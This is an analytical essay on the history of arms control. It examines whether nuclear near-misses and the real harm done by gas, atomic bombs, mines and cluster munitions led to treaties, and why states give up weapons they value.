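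By March 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time, and Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five. A misunderstanding made compromise harder. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in an informal conversation without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, which Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, described as a substantial reduction from 12 to 20. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer and found that the Americans now wanted more.

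The Americans had also overestimated how hard it would be to tell explosions from earthquakes. After a series of underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office concluded that it would be much harder than the experts had thought. The office had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

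Even a compromise on the number of inspections might not have been enough. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Cuban crisis had not reduced this transparency–security trade-off. When the final talks opened in July 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The limited ban avoided the problem because each side could monitor the other's tests in the air, in space and under water without sending inspectors.

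The Limited Test Ban Treaty modestly restricted the arms race. It ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which Burr and Montford consider a significant success for public health. But they argue that the treaty made nuclear weapons easier for both countries to develop, because underground tests became routine. The United States began preparing a series of larger underground tests in August 1963, the month it signed the treaty.

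### The claim that leaders learn restraint

Many writers nevertheless see the crisis as the start of a general pattern. Responsible Statecraft (2022) says that the missile crisis, together with other factors, "led directly to the Test Ban Treaty", which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on strategic weapons. Buchleiter argued in *Crises as Catalysts* that the moments when nuclear war seemed closest have led to important steps towards arms control, and hoped in 2022 that the war in Ukraine might do the same.

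The idea also appears in academic theory. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, applied the concept of learning to relations between the superpowers. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* offers a psychological account of how such learning might happen. In this account, leaders of new nuclear states try to use their weapons to change the status quo, cause a crisis and become afraid of imminent war. Fear makes people less willing to take risks if they believe they have some control over the danger, but has less effect if they believe they have no control or complete control. A leader who has just negotiated a way out of a crisis would feel some control, so fear should have the most influence then.

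Khrushchev is perhaps the best candidate for a leader who learned in this way. In an undergraduate thesis, *Back from the Brink*, Weil (2011) compared theories of learning with other explanations for Khrushchev's behaviour, including the nuclear balance, the split with China and domestic politics. Weil concluded that the missile crisis was a formative event that led Khrushchev to reconsider his beliefs.

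According to *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Khrushchev already thought before the crisis that a nuclear war would be suicidal, but he was willing to use nuclear weapons for blackmail and later regretted doing so in Cuba. If that is right, he may have learned from the crisis that threats were more dangerous than he had supposed. That would be a stronger reason to stop making threats than to sign a treaty on nuclear testing, which his government had wanted since the mid-1950s.

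### What leaders did after nuclear crises

Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), set out to check the general claim. Her doctoral dissertation at King's College London examined how Cold War nuclear crises affected US-Soviet arms control, according to IGCC's *Sarah Bidgood*, and she has continued the work using archival records and other primary sources.

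She identifies past nuclear crises and examines the policies leaders pursued afterwards. She also uses psychological research on "wakeup calls" to ask whether a near-miss taught leaders something new or they acted on what they already believed. After a crisis, a leader can conclude that the weapons nearly caused a catastrophe, or that strength and firm nerves prevented one. The leader's earlier beliefs may affect which conclusion seems obvious.

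Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, reports that arms control followed some crises but not others. Where it did follow, leaders' earlier belief in its value explains the outcome better than any lesson from the crisis. Kennedy had supported arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis, which she thinks gave him a "window of opportunity" to act on that view. A president who believed stronger forces were the best protection against nuclear war might respond to the next crisis by building more weapons. Bidgood (2024), in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, concludes that electing leaders who already value arms control is a better route to negotiations than waiting for a crisis to persuade them.

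The finding about Kennedy is well supported, since he was pressing for a test ban before the crisis and had set a date for it. The general finding is harder to assess because, in both summaries, Bidgood names only the Cuban crisis and does not explain how she decided what counted as a crisis or as arms control following one. With few cases, those choices could change the result.

Belief is also difficult to separate from opportunity. Even if every leader who signed a treaty after a crisis already favoured arms control, the crisis might still have been necessary. In the later *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, Bidgood asks whether belief in mutual restraint is enough on its own and proposes that crises and beliefs work together. Kennedy's record suggests that they do, because he held the same views throughout 1961 and 1962 without getting a treaty.

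Supporters of a larger American arsenal have drawn the opposite lesson from the same events. They cite four crises, including Cuba, as proof that having more nuclear weapons lets a state force its rival to back down. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes this reading and disputes it, but anyone who accepts it would come out of a crisis wanting more weapons.

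### Able Archer and the 1983 war scare

Ronald Reagan is a harder test case than Kennedy because he came to office as a critic of arms control and later signed the INF Treaty. In November 1983, between those two events, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some historians believe Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

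US-Soviet relations were already bad. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and the United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that Soviet leaders feared could destroy Moscow with little warning. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts that an American general, Leonard Perroots, received warnings during the exercise that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. He chose not to respond, which may have prevented an accidental war. The article draws on a book by the historian Nate Jones, who argues from newly declassified documents that the world came very close to disaster.

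Other historians think the danger has become a myth. Buchleiter cites Simon Miles, who found from declassified documents that Warsaw Pact leaders did not seriously consider the exercise a likely cover for a first strike. The two accounts are partly compatible, because some Soviet units could have gone on alert as a precaution while the leadership thought an attack unlikely. The alert would still have been dangerous if Perroots had responded with his own, but that is a different danger from a Soviet government preparing to strike first.

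Reagan's reaction matters more to this question than how close war really was, because a leader can learn from a danger he overestimates. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) reports that Reagan became concerned that Soviet talk of an American attack might be more than propaganda. However, it dates this change to the build-up of the war scare before Able Archer, so the exercise itself cannot have been the original cause.

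A treaty did not follow quickly either. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks later that November, when the new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The INF Treaty came four years later, after Gorbachev had come to power and the two sides had made progress on inspections. Its central idea dated from 1981, two years before the exercise, when Reagan proposed that both sides give up all missiles of this type. Fear of war may well have made Reagan more willing to talk, but it is hard to give Able Archer much of the credit for a treaty that needed a new Soviet leader and used an earlier proposal.

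### Crises followed by delay or more weapons

The Berlin crisis of 1961, by contrast, made restraint on nuclear testing harder to defend. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, in the middle of the crisis, ending a pause of almost three years. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Both governments had already been under pressure from their armed forces to resume testing.

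A smaller confrontation had already wrecked one possible agreement. By the spring of 1960 negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban that would have exempted small underground tests, and they hoped to settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

The alert of October 1973 is weak evidence that near-misses lead to treaties. During the Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces on a higher state of readiness to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. Within nine months the superpowers had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. But they were already meeting and signing agreements regularly, and had signed one on preventing nuclear war only four months before the alert. A treaty in 1974 would not have been surprising even without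 the alert.

In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir. E-International Relations' *At The Brink of Nuclear War* calls the fighting the first military confrontation between the two new nuclear states, and notes that some consider it the closest approach to nuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis. That February, in Lahore, the two governments had promised to negotiate an agreement to notify each other of missile tests. They did not sign one until 2005, after another major standoff in 2001–02, and both continued to build nuclear weapons.

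The table shows how many years passed between each crisis and the next agreement in which the same rivals restricted their weapons or forces. It also includes the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, another of the four crises that supporters of nuclear superiority cite.

| Crisis | Next agreement | Years | Had talks begun before the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 2 | Yes, in 1958 |
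| Cuba, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 0.8 | Yes, in 1958 |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Agreement on reducing border forces, 1990 | 21 | No |
| Middle East alert, 1973 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 0.7 | Not on this treaty, but negotiators had discussed a similar limit in 1960 |
| Able Archer, 1983 | INF Treaty, 1987 | 4 | Yes, in 1980 |
| Kargil, 1999 | Agreement on missile tests, 2005 | 6 | Yes, in February 1999 |

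The two shortest gaps, after Cuba and the 1973 alert, ended with treaties on nuclear testing, which negotiators had been discussing for years. The longest gap followed the only crisis for which no arms talks had begun. The Berlin row needs caution because the Cuban crisis came between Berlin and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and crediting both crises with the treaty counts one success twice.

The agreements also differ in importance. India and Pakistan promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and to keep those tests away from the border, while the INF Treaty eliminated an entire class of missiles. The count of years leaves out any arms buildup that accompanied a treaty. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union expanded its long-range missile force and had roughly caught up with the United States by about the end of the decade.

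### How a near-miss could help

The clearest evidence that a crisis changed a leader's beliefs would be that the leader opposed a limit beforehand and wanted it afterwards. Kennedy does not fit this pattern, and Khrushchev fits it only in part. Reagan comes closer, but he had offered to eliminate the missiles before the war scare.

A crisis might instead help a leader who already wants a deal, because colleagues and legislators who would normally object may be quieter after a fright. Bidgood gives this account of Kennedy, and it is plausible, although Kennedy's military advisers were slow to agree. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted "an energetic test program in all environments". They accepted the test ban treaty only when the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. Opposition was weak by the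 time the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but Kennedy had won some of that support by agreeing to keep testing underground.

Near-misses might also lead to treaties through public pressure. Burr and Montford write that the missile crisis renewed public concern about nuclear war, and they credit years of campaigning with helping to make the treaty popular. But most of that campaigning was about fallout and began well before 1962. Able Archer could hardly have created public pressure at the time, because the public did not know about the warnings Perroots had received. The large protests against the nuclear arms race in the early 1980s had other causes.

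An opening helps little unless somebody has a proposal ready. Buchleiter emphasises the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration set up in September 1961. While the talks in Geneva were stuck, its staff helped work out a limited ban that needed no on-site inspections. That preparation allowed negotiators to finish in ten days in July 1963. Speed may have mattered, because the two leaders who had lived through the crisis did not stay in office much longer. Kennedy was assassinated that November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following year.

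The evidence that prepared proposals mattered is better than the evidence that changed beliefs did, because historians can compare the August 1962 draft directly with the final treaty. The role of prepared proposals also makes the near-miss less important, since a ready proposal might have succeeded after some other opening, such as a change of leader or the worsening quarrel between Moscow and Beijing.

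### Forgotten crises and secret ones

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember Cuba partly because a treaty followed, while crises that produced no treaty receive less attention. Suppose a treaty followed three out of ten crises, and historians wrote about all three but only two of the other seven. A reader would find treaties after three of five crises, a rate of 60% instead of the true 30%.

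Some agreements would also have followed a crisis by coincidence. If crises had no effect and rivals signed agreements at random, averaging one every two years, about 39% of crises would still be followed by an agreement within one year and 63% within two. These percentages would have been higher in the early 1970s, when diplomacy was busier. Testing whether crises lead to treaties therefore requires comparing the periods after crises with calmer periods in which the same rivals were also negotiating.

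Even that comparison could mislead, because an intense arms race can cause both crises and talks. The superpowers were discussing a test ban in 1962 because they were competing in nuclear weapons, and the same competition helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba. Some treaties also followed no obvious near-miss, such as the Washington naval treaty of 1922 and New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. A near-miss is therefore not necessary for a treaty, although it might still make one more likely.

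Secrecy causes a different problem, since leaders cannot learn from a danger they do not know about. According to Buchleiter, American intelligence did not detect over a hundred tactical nuclear weapons that had reached Cuba, so the risk was greater than Kennedy estimated. In September 1983, two months before Able Archer, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a warning of an American missile attack. His decision and Perroots's both stayed secret for years, so neither put public pressure on the governments of the time to negotiate.

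Statistics cannot do much with so few cases. In a chapter on using historical cases to study the risk of nuclear war, Bennett compares the small number of nuclear close calls to the number of space shuttle flights and crashes, and warns that case studies do not completely solve the problem either. The crises also differ from one another. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) uses two variables to distinguish four types, and discusses Cuba and Kargil. For a more convincing test, a researcher would list the crises, including those that became public only later, before looking at what followed, and would record what each leader wanted beforehand. The researcher would also have to decide in advance how soon a treaty must follow a crisis to count as a result, because otherwise almost any later agreement could be credited to Cuba.

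## Do treaties follow when a weapon has actually done great harm?

If shocks make rivals more willing to limit a weapon, the effect should be clearest where the weapon has already killed or maimed many people. Governments can disagree about how close a near-miss came to catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would have been, but casualties remove much of that doubt.

### Gas and the treaty of 1925

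Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915. By the armistice of November 1918, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million. Germany, France and other powers had already renounced, in 1899, projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres the Germans arguably kept to that wording, because they released the chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, but both sides later fired gas shells.

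Governments did not ban gas immediately after the war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how Britain raised the matter in 1920 with a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The officers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. They also thought that nobody could stop laboratory research, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war. A sub-committee at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 largely agreed, but the American delegation, under public pressure, insisted on a ban on use. The treaty containing the ban never entered into force because France disliked its provisions on submarines and refused to ratify it.

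At a Geneva conference on the arms trade in May 1925, the United States tried again, proposing a ban on exporting gas for use in war. Countries without a chemical industry objected that the ban would stop them buying what their neighbours could make. Many of the chemicals also had industrial uses, and the delegates had no good way to tell a military shipment from a commercial one. Soviet Russia was absent and had shown no willingness to accept restrictions.

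A ban on use avoided most of these difficulties because it did not require states to close factories, admit inspectors or give up their stocks. The delegates took their wording from the failed Washington treaty and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. Because the protocol was a contract among its parties, it did not protect a country that had not joined or one that used gas first. Many governments spelled this out in their reservations. The United States, which had proposed the ban, did not ratify the protocol until 1975, partly because its chemical industry campaigned against it.

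Fear of the next war motivated the ban, as well as past suffering. Lord Robert Cecil, who kept the subject alive at the League, warned mainly of what aircraft might do to cities. The Polish delegate, General Sosnkowski, persuaded the conference to add bacteriological warfare, although League experts had found no use of it in the First World War. The treaty therefore banned the use of bacteriological weapons, which had caused almost no casualties, along with gas, which had caused a million.

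Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas in China soon afterwards. Neither the Allies nor the Axis used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation explains that restraint at least as well as the Geneva Protocol does.

### Why chemical disarmament took until 1993

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later added nerve agents. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, and UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical attacks had taken place. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed several thousand people. As Zanders points out, the Protocol does not restrain a government fighting insurgents, because it applies only between its parties.

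The war first led the UN to set up a mechanism in 1987 through which the Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons, with the Protocol as its legal basis. Governments then signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, requires them to destroy their stocks, and provides for inspections.

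Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran probably helped bring about the treaty banning chemical weapons. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* says governments were responding both to the extensive use of gas in that war and to the growing number of states that could make chemical weapons. But the disarmament conference in Geneva had set up a working group on a chemical treaty in 1980, three years before Iraq's first large attacks, and the text was still unfinished when the war ended in 1988.

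Much else changed around the same time. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of suspect sites, around the time it also reversed its position on inspections in the missile talks. In 1990 the two superpowers, which held most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas and dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until other countries had joined the treaty.

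Negotiators also had an answer to the problem that had defeated the export ban in 1925. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A factory may hold tonnes of a chemical to make dye, but not to fill shells. Zanders traces this idea to League committees that took up the questions left unresolved in 1925. Chemical companies helped to design inspections they could accept.

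Gas did far more harm in 1915–18 than in the 1980s, yet the earlier war produced the weaker treaty. The clearest difference is that by the early 1990s the two countries with the most chemical weapons had already decided to get rid of most of them.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. The following January, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan under which the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

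The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. States and companies could still run research reactors and some power plants under licence.

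Under this arrangement, inspectors would not have had to work out what a national enrichment plant was for. Only the Authority could lawfully have run one, so finding a national plant would have been enough to show a violation. The Authority would also have spread its plants around the world. The Acheson–Lilienthal Committee, on whose report Baruch drew, had recommended this so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

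Baruch added penalties, which the earlier report had left out. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, too quickly for long debates. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a detailed history of these proposals, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth arguing over. They note that the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war, with or without a veto.

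The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban the use, production and possession of atomic weapons. Every party would destroy its stocks within three months. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, adds that each state would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. According to Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), a cable sent the evening of Gromyko's proposal, a committee would meanwhile consider how to police production and devise sanctions.

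The 1925 gas protocol had banned a weapon without providing for inspections. Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal* reported in July that the Dutch representative, Eelco van Kleffens, had reminded the commission that thirty countries signed the protocol and all the major states went on with research. Gromyko still argued in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

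### Who would go first

Both proposals would have ended with no atomic bombs and some form of international control. They differed in the order of the steps, and that order determined which country would be exposed if the process stopped halfway.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium. | States ban atomic weapons. |
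| **Next** | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages. | The United States destroys its bombs within three months. |
| **Last** | Once controls work, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has. | States put international controls into effect. |
| **Exposed if the process stops halfway** | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its resources. | The United States, which has given up its bombs without any check on Soviet work. |

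Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, told President Truman that Moscow had "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, Moscow would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could leave after the early stages having given up very little.

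Negotiators can sometimes solve such a problem by dividing the concessions into small matching steps. That was hard in 1946 because the two sides' concessions were so different. The United States could have dismantled bombs a few at a time and rebuilt them if the deal failed, but the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a mine or a laboratory secret again once American bomber crews knew it.

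The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. After Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, warned that the delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have kept his veto. Soviet records described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he followed the talks closely, but not that he wanted an agreement. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko argued that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter, according to Kihss (1946). The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

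Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that neither government showed any willingness to change its stated position. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They have much better sources for Washington than for Moscow, but Stalin's bomb programme is strong evidence by itself.

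The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the American and Soviet governments how valuable the bomb was as well as how terrible. Neither had suffered the attack, and each could hope to be the one holding the weapon next time. The shock did make politicians consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which describe such brief openings. This one lasted less than a year. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had largely given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt to seek international control in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb.

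### Landmines and cluster munitions

In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that landmines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. Many were farmers and children in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, where the mines stayed in the ground after the fighting ended. Six organisations that worked with victims or on human rights started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

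Governments first tried to limit anti-personnel mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states restrict particular weapons by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. After talks in 1995 and 1996, they agreed that armies must make these mines detectable and, outside marked and guarded fields, fit them with devices that destroy or disable them after a time, but they did not agree on a ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

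The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, and the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, although it can ask for more time for clearance. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

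Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which fail to explode and then act like mines. The United States dropped about 270 million of these bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and perhaps 80 million did not go off. They went on killing farmers for decades without leading to a treaty. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war.

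That November, members of the 1980 convention again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty does not cover weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. This exception let some armies keep newer anti-tank weapons.

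The war in Lebanon, where new casualties appeared daily, seems to have affected the timing, because the treaty followed it so soon. Laos had suffered far more, but by 2006 campaigners and governments had the mine treaty to copy and knew they could leave a deadlocked forum. Negotiating elsewhere would have been useless in 1946, because an agreement without the United States or the Soviet Union would have left out either the only country with the bomb or the one most likely to build it next.

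### Chernobyl and the duty to inform

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. About thirty people died within a few months, and radioactive material reached much of Europe.

Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions in Vienna. The first, which entered into force a month later, requires a state to report promptly any accident at its reactors or other nuclear facilities, including military ones, that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. The report must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The second convention arranges for emergency help. Nuclear-armed states did not bind themselves to report accidents involving their weapons, but said they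 would do so voluntarily.

These treaties, though not about arms control, show what governments will accept when the harm is fresh and the technology is useful to them. Reporting an accident is a small burden on a state compared with closing a reactor. Negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines on accident reporting that the agency had published in January 1985. Eight years passed before states adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety, and even that relies on national regulators and on governments reviewing each other's reports. It sets no limit on reactors and does not require inspections.

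### Limits agreed before any harm

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the Moon, which no country had done. The treaty did not ban long-range missiles, although they pass through space on the way to their targets, so both superpowers kept the weapons they relied on.

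In October 1995 the members of the 1980 convention agreed in Vienna on a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had been developing such weapons, but the lasers had blinded few soldiers, if any. The protocol still allows range-finders and other lasers that may blind people by accident, and it does not expressly forbid states to make or store blinding laser weapons.

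At the same meeting, the same governments failed to agree on landmines, which were hurting some 24,000 people a year. The amount of harm doesn't explain why they limited lasers before mines. Many armies had large stocks of mines and plans that depended on them, while few officers would object to losing a laser still under development.

### What harm does to the terms

Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a limit on a weapon. Artillery has never faced a general ban, though it killed far more soldiers than gas in the First World War. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. States did not agree on rules for incendiary weapons until 1980, and those rules mainly restrict their use near civilians.

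Where an agreement did follow, the delay varied with what it required states to do. The years in this table run from the end of the attacks, war or accident to the signing of the agreement.

| Harm | Agreement | Years | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915–18 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 6.6 | Do not use gas first |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 | Test only underground |
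| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification convention, 1986 | 0.4 | Tell other states about accidents |
| Gas in the Iran–Iraq war, 1983–88 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 4.4 | Destroy all chemical weapons and accept inspections |
| Cluster munitions in Lebanon, 2006 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 2.3 | Give up nearly all cluster munitions |

The results depend on the starting dates. Counting from the bombing of Laos would give cluster munitions a delay of 35 years, and counting from 1918 would give the Chemical Weapons Convention a delay of 74. Landmines are not in the table because their harm built up over many wars and has no obvious end date. The table also does not prove that each agreement resulted from the harm listed beside it. For example, the 1963 treaty owed more to fallout from later tests than to Hiroshima.

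States agreed most quickly to share information. In 1925 they agreed to restrict the use of gas but kept their stocks and factories. A ban on possessing cluster munitions came quickly too, but governments that wanted to keep the weapons could stay out of it. The main owners of chemical weapons joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had decided they could manage without them.

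## Do states give up weapons they value?

Sceptics of arms control think that states ban only the weapons they do not need, so the superpowers' readiness to give up chemical weapons would not surprise them. This claim is hard to test because it easily becomes circular. If the only evidence that a government did not need a weapon is that it accepted a ban, no treaty could count against the claim. A fair test needs evidence from before the agreement, such as what the government was spending on the weapon, whether its forces had it in service, and what its military advisers said about it.

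"Need" also covers several stakes. A state may already hold the weapon, so a ban would make it destroy weapons it has paid for and trained people to use. Or it may hold none but expect to want some in a future war. Either way, it loses less if it has a substitute, and it will compare its loss with its rival's. These considerations can conflict. An army may readily scrap a large stock if another weapon does the same job, while a country that owns no mines may refuse a ban because it fears an invasion.

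### The American renunciation of 1969

In 1969 the United States had a working biological arsenal that included the agents of anthrax and tularaemia, and fungi meant to destroy enemy crops. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, though no other government had promised anything in return.

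Nixon acted after a review that his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested. Officials doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle. Germs take days to make people ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight affect how far the germs travel and how long they survive, and a contagious disease could spread to American troops or allies. Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". According to his speechwriter William Safire, he also said in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The country also kept its chemical weapons.

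Another argument concerned relative advantage. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned that germs could become a cheap way for poorer states to kill on a large scale, and that American research would show them how. Few countries could afford a large nuclear arsenal, so the United States had more to lose than most from the spread of a cheap alternative.

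Nixon also had political reasons. A nerve-gas accident in Utah had killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and protesters were condemning the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons was a popular step that left the chemical arsenal intact.

The United States gave up biological weapons even though they probably worked. Trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that aircraft could spread agents over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep some capability. The United States gave the weapons up because it had other ways to deter an attack and did not want more countries to have them.

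Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a single ban that also covered chemical weapons, which the United States opposed. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975. Britain's draft had included a procedure for investigating suspected violations. The final text instead let a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The United States could accept such weak terms because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, so the treaty required little more of it and might restrain others.

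### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that concealed work on biological weapons. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

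Signing a treaty does not prove that a state has given up a weapon. The Soviet Union valued its biological weapons, and it could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and keep them because the convention provided for no inspections. Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification protocol.

Historians know less about why Soviet leaders expanded the programme than about how they hid it. One plausible reason is that the leaders came to expect more of the weapons. Genetic engineering began in the early 1970s, just as the convention was taking effect, and Soviet scientists told the leadership it could produce more effective agents. Some officials also seem to have assumed the American renunciation was a trick. They were largely wrong, although a Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

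### Who stays out of the bans

Later treaties allow a broader comparison. The table covers three bans that countries wanting to keep the weapon could simply refuse to join.

| Treaty | Parties in 2026 | Joined although they had made or held the weapon | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban, 1997 | About 160 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy and others | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas and others |
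| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and others | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas, Brazil, Poland and others |
| Nuclear prohibition, 2017 | 75 | No current holder | All nine nuclear-armed states |

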